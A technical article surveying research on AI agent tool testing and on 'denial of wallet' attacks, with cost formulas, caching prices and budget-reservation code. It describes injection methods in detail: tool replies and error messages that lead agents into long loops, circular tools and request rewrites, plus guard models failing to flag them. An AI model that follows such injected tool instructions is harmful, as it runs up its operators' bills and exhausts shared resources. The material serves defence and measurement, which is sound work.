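A broken test can pass a server that doesn't recheck state. The change may not have happened, may have affected the wrong record, or may have come before the first read. One way to find out is to disable the server's recheck on purpose and see whether the test fails.

Zheng and colleagues tested nine defective versions of the predicate guard. One that checked the wrong record let through 36.2% of the actions that harmful changes had made unsafe. One that lacked the permission condition and one that read the permission from an outdated cache each let through 20%.

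Removing only the integrity condition let nothing through, because the condition against repeating a completed action refused the same calls. Removing only the repetition condition let through 10%, and removing both let through 15%. The integrity condition therefore catches unsafe actions when the repetition condition is missing, but the test can't detect that the integrity condition is missing while the repetition condition is in place. A tester who finds such an overlap can add a case that only the integrity condition would catch.

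EnvOS, the simulated workplace from Kadu and colleagues, runs checks of this kind before it admits a task. The change must happen only after the application has served the old value, and at most once. Nothing outside the change's intended scope may change, and what the agent can see must match the stored data. A scripted agent that follows the right route must be able to finish the task, while deliberately limited agents must fail. The scoring program must reject corrupted results and accept valid ones. Any requirement that EnvOS can't assess does not count as passed.

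After each run, EnvOS first checks whether the trial was valid, then whether the agent succeeded. If a change fires too early, the trial is invalid and doesn't count against the agent. An agent that runs out of allowed actions in a valid trial has failed.

Even this much checking leaves errors. Kadu and colleagues fed the system deliberately corrupted records of test runs. It accepted none of the 26 records in one set as clean, but it caught only 25 of 39 in a set from outside the project. Simple checks of the logs caught four. A server test is simpler than a simulated workplace, but testers should be just as suspicious of its logs.

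### Tests that examine the agent

Another kind of test changes the replies the agent sees without changing the server's data. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool that runs an agent against its real MCP server and records every reply. The tool then repeats the task from the recording but alters only one reply, for example by replacing a current figure with an old one. If the agent makes a new call in response, the tool sends it to the live server. A developer can then add a fix and rerun the agent against the same fault.

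ShiftGuard changes the data on the server and keeps the call the same. AgentCheck changes only a reply, so it tests whether an agent notices that the reply is out of date. It can't show whether a server would refuse a stale write, because the record on the server hasn't changed.

Agents often fail to flag stale data. AgentCheck has 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 kinds of fault. In the stale-data scenarios, an agent passes if it points out that the information may be old. Five agent configurations together passed 25 of 50 such tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best overall result, passing 105 of 120 tests, but it passed only five of its ten stale-data tests. In one scenario, the task was to find India's current population, and the altered reply contained the 2011 census figure. Three of the five configurations presented that figure as current, although the reply included the year.

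Fixes that worked for other faults did little for stale data. Retrying failed calls helped the weakest model, Llama 3.3, pass all ten timeout tests, up from three. With any of the fixes, it still passed only three or four of the stale-data tests. An old value looks like any other reply, so a program gets no error to react to, as it would after a timeout.

Most of these models are well behind current ones. Mazumder and Lia wrote the stale-data scenarios themselves and present the findings as a hypothesis. They also warn that a confirmed fix applies to one fault in one scenario and does not guarantee that the agent is safe. Because the first run makes real tool calls, they recommend using a read-only server or an isolated copy.

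Other benchmarks actually change the environment during the task. EnvOS is one, and Zheng and colleagues also name τ²-bench and Gaia2, in which another actor or the clock changes shared data. These are closer to real work than AgentCheck, but a success can come from a careful agent, a helpful page or a working guard. To find out which, the tester has to vary one of them and hold the others constant. EnvOS does this for the page by making the same change in every run and varying only what the agent sees before it confirms. It is therefore a good way to choose what a confirmation page should show, but the server still needs its own barrier test.

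TOCTOU-Bench doesn't test the server. Even if a company added a perfect guard to its server, Lilienthal and Hong's method would label the same plans as vulnerable. But the benchmark can help a tester find pairs of calls worth checking with a barrier test.

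## How tool replies keep an agent calling

A server can pass every barrier test and still run up its callers' bills, because rechecking state doesn't limit how many calls an agent makes or how much it writes in each one. Model providers and hosts usually cap the length of a single response. An attack that provokes one very long answer can therefore produce at most M output tokens, where M is the cap. If the attacker gets the agent to continue for n responses, the ceiling rises to

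n × M

With a cap of 16,384 tokens, for example, six responses can reach 98,304.

### One more step each time

Suppose our snapshot agent counts rows with a tool from an outside company. An honest server returns the count in its first reply. A malicious server replies several times that the count is partly finished and requests the next step, before returning the correct number. Each extra call uses one of the agent's 20 calls, but the count is right, so the agent's operator has little reason to suspect anything.

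Each of these calls is reasonable by itself. The latest reply shows progress and gives a next step, and if the agent stopped, it wouldn't have the row count it needs. The history contains the earlier calls but normally no running total of the tokens or money spent, because the host and the provider keep those figures. The model therefore weighs one small step against an unfinished task, and can't compare the total spent so far with what a row count should cost.

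Zhou, Zheng and colleagues built such an attack in *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) by altering the text that 185 ordinary tool servers show to an agent. The altered server asks the agent to include a step number and a long, useless list in each call. If the list is complete, the server reports progress and asks for the next step. If the agent shortens the list, the server asks it to repeat the step. After the last step, the server returns the original tool's result unchanged. They used a search program to try small changes to the wording and keep those that most reliably lengthened the calls.

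Across six models and 464 queries, the agents wrote an average of 57,255 to 90,298 output tokens per query, depending on the model and the set of tasks. With the original servers, the averages ranged from 87 to 1,298. A version written by hand, without the search, still led agents to write 32,853 to 71,032 tokens, although it worked on fewer queries. Most of the extra output therefore came from the basic design, which an attacker could copy without much skill.

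The attack also raised energy use by a factor of roughly 100 to 560 and slowed a harmless workload running alongside it on the same hardware to about half its normal speed.

For safety, Zhou and colleagues ran these tests in an emulated agent with simulated tools that gave fixed replies. Every task needed only one tool, and the models, which included Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large, are well behind current ones. A stronger model might detect that a simple lookup is taking too many steps, but these results can't show whether it would. They also don't show how long an agent would keep calling tools. Zhou and colleagues gave a competing attack six tool calls to match their own, and their averages were 58% to 92% of the 98,304 tokens that six full-length responses would allow. With more steps, the totals would probably have been higher.

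### Tools that refer to one another

Several tools can create a loop together, even if none of their replies prompts the agent to call the same tool again. In our example, a checklist tool could recommend a review tool, which recommends a validation tool, which finds the checklist incomplete. A host that only blocks identical calls in a row would miss this loop, because each call differs from the one before.

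In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) wrote 14 such tools and spread them over three MCP servers. Some prompt the agent to repeat a verification with a higher count each time. Others form a chain of stages, from analysis to finalization, whose last stage sends the agent back to the first. The rest add side tasks, such as testing unusual inputs or trying another approach. The tools contain only simple logic and appear in the agent's tool list alongside normal ones.

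The team tested two agents with and without the extra tools. One was a coding agent, Qwen-Code, with 44 normal tools. Adding the 14 attack tools multiplied its total token use by 5.5 to 142.4, depending on the model. The other was a general-purpose agent that chose from 100 normal tools, and its token use rose by a factor of up to 14.59.

Lee and colleagues also tried NoWait, which suppresses words such as "wait" that models often use to begin another round of reasoning. It did not reliably prevent the loops. A model can reason briefly before every call and still make far too many calls.

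The setup favoured the attack in some ways. The 14 tools made up 24% of the coding agent's list and 12% of the general agent's, which is a lot for a company that chooses its servers carefully. The agents could also run for 1,000 turns, with up to 20 tool calls per turn. The 142.4 figure comes from only seven programming problems, which Lee and colleagues chose because every model could solve them under normal conditions.

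Loops also arise without an attacker. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "infinite agentic loop" for an agent that repeats model calls, tool calls or handoffs because nothing effectively limits the feedback between them. IAL-Scan, the paper's program, checks an agent's code for such loops without running it. It should work for loops that a developer has built into the workflow, but a loop that comes only from an outside server's replies would leave no trace in the code, except perhaps the missing limit.

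### A request that takes the long way round

A caller can lengthen a task without controlling any tool. *Sponge Tool Attack* (Li and Wang, 2026) assumes an attacker who can only send requests to a public agent, whose platform pays for the work. A language model rewrites an ordinary request so that it asks for the same thing but leads the agent to make more tool calls. The rewritten text doesn't name any tools or tell the agent to repeat itself, so it looks like a careful user wrote it.

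Li and Wang score each rewrite with

5 × min(K / K_max, 1) + 5 × (c − 1) / 2

where K is the number of tool calls the agent made, K_max is the most it may make, and c measures how similar the two texts are in meaning, up to 1 for identical texts. Suppose the limit is 15 calls and the original request takes three, which scores 1. A rewrite that takes nine calls with a similarity of 0.9 scores 3 − 0.25 = 2.75, so it counts as a success. A second model studies the successful rewrites and extracts general strategies from them. The attacker can then rewrite each new request once, without trying it out first.

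This score penalizes changes in meaning fairly lightly. Under a 15-call limit, one extra call adds 0.33 points, while a fall in similarity from 1 to 0.9 subtracts only 0.25. Similar wording also doesn't guarantee that the agent's answer stays correct.

The tests covered six models, four agent frameworks and 1,775 examples, with limits of 15 and 40 calls. These limits cap the possible increase, so a request that normally takes three calls can grow at most fivefold under the lower limit and about thirteenfold under the higher one. Li and Wang left out requests that already reached the limit before any rewriting, since their call counts could not increase. The results would therefore overstate the effect on a platform where many tasks already run to the limit.

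### Errors that prescribe another try

An attacker can also put the instructions for a loop in an error message, because hosts commonly pass errors to the model so that it can correct itself. *CARI* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on coding agents that had to repair a failing test in a small to-do application. The attacker controlled the application's backend service but had no access to the agent, its files or its prompt.

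1. The agent runs a validation, which fails.
2. The service's error message blames an unfinished cache recovery and prescribes a rebuild followed by another validation.
3. The message also sets a number of attempts, N, and describes every failure before the last attempt as expected.
4. The agent rebuilds the cache, runs the validation again and receives the same message.

Repeated failure would normally be a reason to stop. Here the agent was told in advance why calls would fail, so each failure seems to confirm that the recovery is going as planned.

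The table shows the tokens that agents used in the Python version of the application when the attack succeeded.

| Model | Normal task | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5,500 | 1.23 million | 2.7 million |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6,200 | 1.46 million | 3.5 million |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5,100 | 1.60 million | 4.0 million |
| Qwen3-Coder | 3,700 | 1.88 million | 4.9 million |
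| Codestral-2508 | 9,500 | 13.2 million | 45.0 million |

Doubling the number of attempts multiplied token use by 2.2 to 3.4, presumably because each later call included more of the earlier results.

Across the five models and four programming languages, 85.3% of attempts succeeded, meaning the agent completed all 100 rounds. The attack also worked against two commercial products, in 7 of 15 trials for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4-mini and 12 of 15 for Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

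Part of the reason may be where the instructions appear. Fu and colleagues placed identical text in a project document, in a log and in the service's direct reply to the agent's action. GPT-5.4-mini followed the text in 8.9% of trials when it was in the document, 35.6% when it was in the log and 93.3% when it was in the reply. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 2.2%, 57.8% and 97.8%. These trials used three other attacks, such as changing file permissions, so they don't measure the effect on retry loops. But they suggest that agents are much more likely to follow instructions in a direct reply to their actions.

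The token counts come from an agent program with no limit on steps, and they leave out every run in which the agent refused. This matters most for GPT-5.4-mini, which completed the loop in only 53.3% of its Python trials. If a refusal uses about as many tokens as the normal task, the model's average over all trials would be roughly 262 times the normal count, compared with 491 times for the successful runs alone. All five models are also older than those now in use.

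A system prompt rule forbidding retry loops prescribed by others stopped the loop completely in tests on GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents still completed all the paired harmless tasks. The rule might not help against a server that reports steady progress and never returns an error.

### Requests that fill memory and disks

The attacks so far mainly use up tokens, but a caller can also exhaust the memory or disk space of the machine that runs the agent. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai and colleagues) searched 20 open-source agents for flaws that allow this and found 36 in 16 of them, including AutoGPT, Dify and LangFlow.

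In one example, an agent can download files for a literature review. It allows about ten turns per session and 30 seconds per download, which in practice limits each file to about 300 megabytes. But it never deletes the files, and neither limit applies to the total stored across sessions. A caller who keeps opening new sessions and downloading files could fill a 10-gigabyte disk with about 34 downloads without exceeding either limit.

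Luo and colleagues sort resources by when the agent releases them, because this determines how a caller can exhaust them:

- **After one request:** the caller has to use up everything at once, for example by having the agent load the same huge web page into memory many times.
- **At the end of a session:** the caller keeps adding to the same conversation. One agent stored every database result in memory but by default didn't send the old ones back to the model, so the conversation never became too long to continue.
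- **Never:** the caller can spread the requests over many sessions, as in the download example.

Developers often keep data because they can't predict which files or results the agent will need later. In the five best-known agents, downloaded files and similar tool data accounted for 37.9% of the places where the code stored something permanently. The rest served the developers' own purposes, such as logs.

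The detection tool AgentDoS first analyses an agent's code to find places where a request can make the agent store data without a size limit. A language model then writes ordinary-looking requests that should reach each place. AgentDoS measures how much memory or disk space each request uses, and rewrites the most promising ones until the agent stops responding. All 36 flaws it reported were real. The researchers also examined 103 of the places it had not flagged and found two more flaws.

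The tests made exhaustion easier than it would be on a large server. Where a developer stated no minimum requirements, the agent ran with 4 gigabytes of memory and 10 gigabytes of disk space, and some of the files offered for download were 30 gigabytes. All the agents used GPT-4.1, an old model, but this matters less because the model only has to carry out a plausible download request. AgentDoS needs an agent's source code, so the results don't cover closed commercial agents.

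Luo and colleagues point out that an attacker can fill the disk almost completely, so that the next honest user's request exceeds the limit and crashes the agent. AutoGPT's developers responded to one report by limiting each file to 100 megabytes and each task's folder to one gigabyte, and by deleting the folder when the task ends.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes similar failures in agents with working email, Discord and file access. In one case, about ten large emails disabled a mail server. The agents also had circular conversations and responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no stopping condition. Such a process can keep using resources after the agent reports its task finished, so a limit on the agent's calls would not stop it.

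### What each ratio divides by

The headline figures of these studies look like measurements of the same thing, but they count different quantities and start from different baselines.

| Study | What it counts | Divided by | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens | The same queries with the original tool server | 65.5 to 658 |
| Lee and colleagues, coding agent | Input and output tokens | The same problem without the 14 attack tools | 5.5 to 142.4 |
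| Lee and colleagues, general agent | Input and output tokens | The same question without the 14 attack tools | Up to 14.59 |
| Fu and colleagues | Tokens in successful attacks with 100 attempts | The normal repair task | 491 to 4,755 |

Li and Wang count tool calls, not tokens, so their results don't fit on this scale. Luo and colleagues report no ratio because they measure whether an agent stops responding.

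A very short baseline can produce a very high ratio. The ratio of 658 comes from Mistral Large, which wrote 57,255 tokens under attack and 87 without it. In the same study, Seed-32B wrote 85,037 tokens under attack, but its ratio was only 65.5 because it normally wrote 1,298. Ranking the models by ratio would make Mistral Large seem ten times as vulnerable, although Seed-32B wrote almost 50% more tokens under attack.

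The two papers also average differently. Zhou and colleagues divide one average by another. Lee and colleagues calculate a ratio for each problem and then average the ratios, so a single problem whose normal run used unusually few resources can raise the result. With only seven problems, the effect could be noticeable.

The figures also depend heavily on the experimenters' settings. Fu and colleagues measured a ratio for Codestral of 1,389 with 50 attempts and 4,755 with 100. They acknowledge that the results reflect the number of attempts they chose and are not an upper limit. A company whose agents stop after 20 calls would not see either ratio.

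A company setting a budget needs the absolute costs. At $10 per million output tokens, the 658-fold increase raises the cost of a query from less than a tenth of a cent to about 57 cents, which is serious only if it happens often. Codestral's 45 million tokens in a single task would cost $45 even at $1 per million.

### Do correct answers hide the attack?

Earlier loop attacks often stopped agents from finishing their tasks, which gave the victim a reason to investigate. Zhou and colleagues designed their attack so that the agent still finishes its task, and they argue that checking the final answer is therefore not enough. *OTora*, a framework for testing agents, is also designed to inflate an agent's reasoning or tool use while keeping its work correct.

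Zhou and colleagues' results largely support this. Their success rate, which counts only queries where the agent made the long calls and answered correctly, was 1.9 to 19.1 percentage points lower than the agents' normal rate of correct answers. The true loss of accuracy may be smaller, because the success rate excludes correct answers given without the long calls. The result is less surprising than it sounds, since the server always returns the right data to an agent that completes the steps.

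Whether circular tools reduce accuracy depends on the task. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, most models in Lee and colleagues' tests kept between 90% and 102% of their normal accuracy while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens. They contrast this with coding and mathematics, and conclude that the loops can also make results worse. Fu and colleagues defined success as completing all the retries, which doesn't measure whether the agent went on to repair the test. An agent that has run out of disk space gives no answer.

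When the answer is correct, monitors that look for harmful content don't help much either. Zhou and colleagues asked the model to judge whether to abort its own behaviour, and had two safety models, Qwen-Guard-3 and Llama-Guard-3, review the full record of each task. Each flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks. The guard models look mainly for unsafe content, and a long list of numbers contains none. A filter for unusual text also failed, because the server's messages read like ordinary tool documentation.

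The amount of output is much harder to hide. In every combination of model and task set that Zhou and colleagues tested, the attack raised average output at least 65-fold, so a host that compared output with the usual amount for each tool would have had an obvious warning. They recommend this kind of comparison but did not test it.

An attacker could respond by asking for less, since a threefold increase might just mean that a question was difficult, and an honest server may also need several calls to report on a long job. When Zhou and colleagues limited the tokens or calls per session, the attack still worked on most models by using as much of the allowance as possible. The limits reduced the loss, but the host still couldn't tell that the server was malicious.

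## Why long tool sessions grow expensive

The tenth model call in a session usually costs more than the first, because the host resends the whole history with each call and the provider bills for it again. Costs grow this way even without an attack, and a hostile tool only has to increase that growth.

Suppose a session starts with a prompt of P tokens, and every tool result adds T tokens. The first model call has an input of P tokens, the second P + T, and the nth

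P + (n − 1)·T

Adding up the inputs of N calls gives

N·P + N(N − 1)/2 · T

Doubling the number of calls doubles the first term and roughly quadruples the second, because there are twice as many results and the host resends each about twice as often. The formula assumes results of equal size and leaves out the model's own text, which also becomes part of the history.

With P = 2,000 and T = 1,000, five calls use 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000 input tokens. Twenty calls use 40,000 + 190,000 = 230,000, so four times as many calls need 11.5 times the input.

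A large result also adds more tokens the earlier it arrives. In a session of 20 model calls, a 50,000-token log that arrives after the first call goes into 19 later inputs and adds 950,000 tokens to the total. The same log adds only 50,000 if it arrives just before the last call.

OpenAI bills all previous input again, even when it stores the history and the host refers to an earlier response only by its identifier. Under Anthropic's *Pricing*, web search results also count as input, both while the model keeps searching and in later turns. *Pricing* estimates that an average web page uses about 2,500 tokens and a 500-kilobyte research paper about 125,000.

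### How caching lowers the price

A model calculates intermediate values for every token in its input. With prompt caching, the provider stores these values and reuses them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. The reused tokens still count as input, but the provider charges less for them.

For its recent models, OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for at least 30 minutes, then 0.1 or 0.05 times the normal price for each reuse. At the 0.1 rate, sending the same text ten times costs 2.15 times the normal price of sending it once, instead of ten times. Anthropic also charges 1.25 times the normal price to store text for five minutes, and 0.025 to 0.1 times to reuse it, depending on the model.

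The table applies Anthropic's late-2026 prices for Claude Opus 5.5 to our example. A million tokens cost $4 as normal input, $5 to store and $0.20 to reuse.

| Model calls | Input tokens | Input cost without caching | Input cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20,000 | $0.08 | $0.03 |
| 20 | 230,000 | $0.92 | $0.15 |
| 100 | 5,150,000 | $20.60 | $1.51 |

In the 20-call session, the last input contains 21,000 tokens, and the host pays the storage price once for each of them. The other 209,000 tokens are repeats, billed at a twentieth of the normal price. Caching saves 84% here and 93% over 100 calls, but the number of repeated tokens still grows with the square of the number of calls, so going from 20 to 100 calls raises the cached cost about tenfold.

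*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured the savings from caching in over 500 web-research sessions with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Caching reduced costs by 41% to 80%, depending on the model. Nearly all the savings came from a fixed 10,000-token set of instructions at the start. With GPT-5.2, caching only those instructions saved 81.4%, while caching the whole conversation saved 79.3%. However, OpenAI advises that reusing a growing history can save more than caching the instructions alone. OpenAI's advice fits our example better, since tool results make up 190,000 of the 230,000 tokens.

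The discount is easy to lose. A timestamp at the start of the instructions makes every request different, so nothing after it matches the cache. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, changing the name, description or parameters in a tool's definition invalidates the entire cache. The five-minute lifetime runs from the start of each request, so if a manager takes ten minutes to approve a promotion, the next call must store the whole history again.

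Under these rules, a hostile server could also raise the price without lengthening its results, by repeatedly changing its tool descriptions or taking more than five minutes to reply. If every call in the 20-call session missed the cache, the input would cost $1.15, more than it would without caching. This attack is inferred from the billing rules, not from an experiment. A host can prevent it by fixing the tool list for the session and setting a short timeout.

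### Denial of wallet before AI agents

Attacks that run up a victim's bill became a research subject in serverless computing, where a developer uploads a function and the cloud provider runs as many copies as the traffic requires. The provider charges for the time the function runs. A flood of requests that would overwhelm an ordinary server makes a serverless platform start more copies, so the service stays up and its owner pays for the extra running time.

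*Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) defined the attack as deliberately triggering such functions, continually and in large numbers, until the victim's money runs out. The phrase had already appeared in a report by the security organisation OWASP, and others had called the attack "denial of capital". Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded case, so they worked out what one might cost.

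Their model used a function that shrinks a phone photo in about three seconds. If 1,000 machines each sent 2,000 requests an hour, the owner would pay roughly $40,000 a month for 1.44 billion requests, or less than three thousandths of a cent each. An attacker can also make each request more expensive by sending a larger image. Shrinking an image 8,640 pixels across took about 40 times as long as shrinking one 540 pixels across.

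Kelly and colleagues expected the most effective attackers to be slow. They describe "leeches", programs that call a function at a rate low enough to pass for normal use. A start-up might mistake this traffic for growth and borrow money to expand. They also point out that a strict usage limit can turn denial of wallet into denial of service, because honest users are blocked once the attacker has used it up.

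With an agent, the victim's host makes each model call itself, so the attacker doesn't have to send the requests. One large tool result raises the cost of every later call.

### How much a hostile tool added to the bill

Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Persistent Billable State*, with an attacker who controls only the replies from a tool the agent already uses. The attacker can raise the cost by enlarging the history, getting the model to write longer answers, or prompting more calls. Longer answers matter because output usually costs more than input, five times as much at Anthropic's current prices.

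They built six attacks from these methods. Four enlarge the history: one returns bulky text every time, one varies the text's form and length, one starts small and grows later, and one adjusts the size based on whether the agent keeps calling. The fifth asks for long answers, and the sixth passes the agent from one tool to another. The basic version returned blocks of 400 to 1,000 tokens with a plausible reason to continue, so no single reply had to be enormous.

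The main study comprised 243 runs, including harmless ones, on six model families: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Large, Llama-3.3-70B, Nemotron-120B and Qwen-3-235B. For each session, Zhang and colleagues divided the total input by the input of the first call:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / p₁

where pᵢ is the number of input tokens in call i. The highest ratio was 14,293, on Mistral-Large. It isn't comparable with the 658-fold increase in output tokens that Zhou and colleagues reported.

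Results varied widely between models. The basic attack had a median ratio of 4,337 on Mistral-Large and 107 on GPT-4o-mini. On Llama-3.3-70B, all nine runs of this attack ended within two turns, and their median ratio was 40, slightly below the 42 for harmless sessions. The attack that started small reached a median of 113 on that model.

Sessions with more turns generally had higher ratios (a correlation of 0.79 across combinations of model and attack), as the formula suggests. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues, attacked and harmless sessions made the same four tool calls, and the average attacked session cost between 0.88 and 1.31 times as much as a harmless one. An attack that can't prolong the session or greatly enlarge its results therefore adds little to the cost.

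### A ratio of 14,293 and a bill of $3.40

Zhang and colleagues were able to price 78 sessions, 69 attacked and nine harmless. At list prices, the most expensive attacked session cost $3.404, and the most expensive harmless one cost $0.025. The median attacked session cost about $0.72, and 51 of the 69 cost more than $0.10.

The ratio is much more striking than the bill because a short baseline inflates it, as in the earlier attack studies. Here the baseline is the first input, and the test sessions began with a request of only two to ten tokens. In our 20-call example, cutting the starting prompt from 2,000 tokens to 100 would make the session cheaper by lowering the total input from 230,000 tokens to 192,000, but the ratio would be about 17 times higher, rising from 115 to 1,920.

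Harmless sessions also have high ratios, with medians between 24 and 55 in five of the six model families, so a ratio of 50 does not indicate an attack. For the basic attack on Mistral-Large, the median was about 180 times the harmless median, which is a fairer measure of the attack's effect than 14,293.

The bill is small because input tokens cost only $2 per million, so $3.40 pays for 1.7 million of them. But $3.40 is not an upper limit, since the experiments capped turns and spending. It was also calculated with all input at full price, so caching might have made the actual bill lower. The savings from caching depend on the provider. In a separate set of 20 sessions per provider, caching saved 50.2% with Mistral but only 0.9% with Groq, where 2% of the input came from the cache.

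The cost becomes serious if many sessions use the same tool. At the average of 82 cents per attacked session, a company with 10,000 sessions a day would pay $8,200 a day, compared with $140 at the average of 1.4 cents per harmless session. This assumes that every session calls the hostile tool and that the attack works as well as it did in the tests. Kelly and colleagues' $40,000 a month also came from a negligible cost per request multiplied by a very large number of requests.

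A single session can also cost far more than $3.40 if the model accepts a longer history. The quadratic growth stops when the history fills the context window, the most text a model can process at once, but most current Claude models have a window of a million tokens. With the window full, each call to Opus 5.5 costs $4 for input, or 20 cents if the whole history is cached, so a hundred calls would cost $400 without caching or about $20 with it.

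Some per-token prices also jump once a prompt passes a certain length. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much for every token in a request if the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and cached tokens count towards that threshold. A tool result that pushes the history just past the threshold would therefore raise the price of all the earlier tokens too.

### Keeping, deleting or compressing old results

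A host can reduce the repeated input by sending less of the history. To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues ran the same tasks with three policies:

- **Keep:** the host sends every earlier tool result in full.
- **Delete:** the host sends the latest result in full and replaces each older one with a short note of where it came from.
- **Compress:** the host replaces older results with short summaries of their facts, written by a fixed program without another model call.

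The team ran two sets of 12 tasks through both Groq and Mistral, for 144 sessions in all. In one set, each new result repeated the facts so far and added useless padding, so the agent didn't need the older results. In the other, each step returned a different record that the agent needed to finish the task.

In the first set, keeping the full history raised the mean session cost by 21.2% to 35.9%, depending on the provider and the policy it was compared with. In the second, two of 12 tasks still worked with each provider after deletion. With compression, 10 worked with one provider and 11 with the other, about as many as with full history.

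The difference was about a hundredth of a cent per session. A whole session cost well under a tenth of a cent, so these were small tasks, and the percentages don't carry over to long ones. In our 20-call example, sending the latest result in full and each older one as a 100-token summary would cut total input from 230,000 tokens to 76,100.

Shortening the history doesn't always lower the bill, because changing earlier text breaks the match with the cache. OpenAI warns that summarising or truncating a conversation can reset cache reuse. Suppose a host has 100,000 tokens of tool results in the cache and pays a twentieth of the normal price to reuse them. If it replaces them with a 50,000-token summary, it pays 1.25 times the normal price to store the summary and breaks even only on the 24th call. With a 10,000-token summary, it breaks even by the third call. Both figures leave out the cost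 of writing the summary, which can be considerable if a model writes it.

Compression works well when a program can identify which facts matter, as it could in these tasks. It is riskier with free text, where a detail that looks useless may turn out to be essential. Compression can also drop the version number that a version guard needs or the idempotency key of an earlier payment, so the host should store both outside the conversation.

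Even a short history can contain a request for another call or for a very long answer, so Zhang and colleagues combine compression with limits that the host enforces before each model call.

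## How to enforce a budget before a call is sent

A budget works only if someone can determine how much a call may use before sending it, and refuse to send it if that would exceed the budget. No single party can do this for every resource.

| Who enforces the limit | What they can limit |
|---|---|
| Tool server | Calls, result size and storage for each caller |
| Host | Model tokens, cost, time and tool calls for each task |
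| Model provider | The length of one response, and spending by a whole account |

A tool server should attach its limits to the caller's authenticated identity. In Luo and colleagues' example, a caller could get around per-session limits and fill a disk by opening new sessions. If the server runs as several copies, they need a shared count, because under the July version of MCP any copy may answer the next request. When the server refuses a call, the error should include the time when the caller may try again, since a vague error tends to lead to another call.

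The server receives no information about model tokens, and the operator of a hostile server has no reason to limit their use. The host therefore has to cap the size of the results it accepts and the number of calls it makes to each server. The drawback of a size cap is that an agent that needs the rest of a long result will make more calls to get it.

The provider's spending cap is the hardest to get around. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, points out that a customer's program can't bypass the limits that OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon enforce on their own systems. But these limits can't apply to just one agent within a session or cover spending across several providers. If one runaway agent uses up the account's allowance, the company's other agents stop too.

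### A check after the call comes too late

The simplest limit in a host adds up the cost after each response and stops the task once the total reaches a limit B. The last call starts while the total is still below B. If one call can cost up to c, the task can therefore spend almost

B + c

and with k calls running at once, almost B + k·c. Suppose a task with a $5 limit has spent $4.90. If the next call fills the context window of Claude Opus 5.5, at $4 for the input alone, the total rises to at least $8.90.

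*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, January 2026) describes a framework that limits the tokens, calls, time and cost of each task. A monitor stops any task that exceeds a limit. Ye and Tan acknowledge that the monitor can't keep a single call from exceeding the token limit, because providers report the full token count only after a response ends. In one of their tests, an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it.

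Even a late check prevents the worst losses. Ye and Tan cite a company with no spending limit whose agents spent eleven days asking each other for clarification and ran up a $47,000 bill.

They also had older Gemini models attempt 70 programming problems with and without a token limit. The limited agents had 50,000 tokens, at most three rounds of revision, and regular reminders of what remained. The other agents had up to six rounds and no reminders. The limited agents used an average of 3,461 tokens, compared with 34,606 for the others. They solved 52.9% of the problems instead of 60.0%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Token use varied too little between the limited runs for any to have reached 50,000, so the reduction must have come from the reminders and the other limits.

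Khan compared late and early checks by giving Claude Sonnet 4 a task that kept it retrying, with a cap of two cents. Three of the limits tested (in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) count steps, and two others track cost but check it after each call. All five let the agent exceed the cap in all 30 runs, while Khan's own program, which checks before each call, never did. The 30 runs were almost identical because the model's randomness was turned off, but the program also stayed within its cap in 160 runs with varied settings.

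### What causes overruns

Khan also searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects and found 63 confirmed overruns from 2023 to April 2026. One Claude Code user spent $235 in four days on a loop that repeatedly compressed the conversation, and a user of another product lost about $2,150. In the Mastra framework, a feature that observes the agent's work used up to two million tokens in a single call. A check made after the call could not have prevented that usage.

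The catalogue has another 47 entries, most of which are missing features that maintainers acknowledged or users requested. The table sorts all 110 entries by their main cause.

| Main cause | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Missing or wrong cost information | 22 |
| Growing history or prompts | 13 |
| Growing storage | 13 |
| No budget feature in the framework | 12 |
| Work delegated to several agents | 11 |
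| Provider settings silently dropped | 6 |
| Images and other media | 6 |

Khan looked specifically for failures, so the catalogue can't show how often agents overspend. The causes also overlap, and two people who sorted the entries independently reached only moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance).

### A balance can be out of date

Checking the balance before a call doesn't prevent overspending if the balance is stale. Suppose a task has $1.00 left and the agent makes two parallel model calls that could each cost up to $0.60. If the host checks the balance for both before charging either, it reads $1.00 each time and sends both calls, which together can cost $1.20. In Peng and Wu's example, two agents overspent a team's daily credits in the same way.

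The remedy, as with the snapshot, is to put the check inside the write. Before sending a call, the host reserves the most that the call could cost:

```sql
UPDATE budgets SET available = available - 0.60, reserved = reserved + 0.60
WHERE task = 'promote-sales' AND available >= 0.60;
```

Before sending a call, the host reserves part of the budget with a predicate guard on the balance, an update that applies only if the balance covers the reserved amount. If the update changes no rows, the host must not send the call. When a call ends, the host charges the actual cost and returns the rest of the reservation.

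| Event | Spent | Reserved | Available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0.00 | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| Host reserves $0.60 for the first call | $0.00 | $0.60 | $0.40 |
| Host refuses the second call | $0.00 | $0.60 | $0.40 |
| First call settles at $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.00 | $0.75 |

The second call now fits within the budget, so a host that queues refused calls could send it. The three amounts always total the original $1.00, so an auditor can check the records by adding them.

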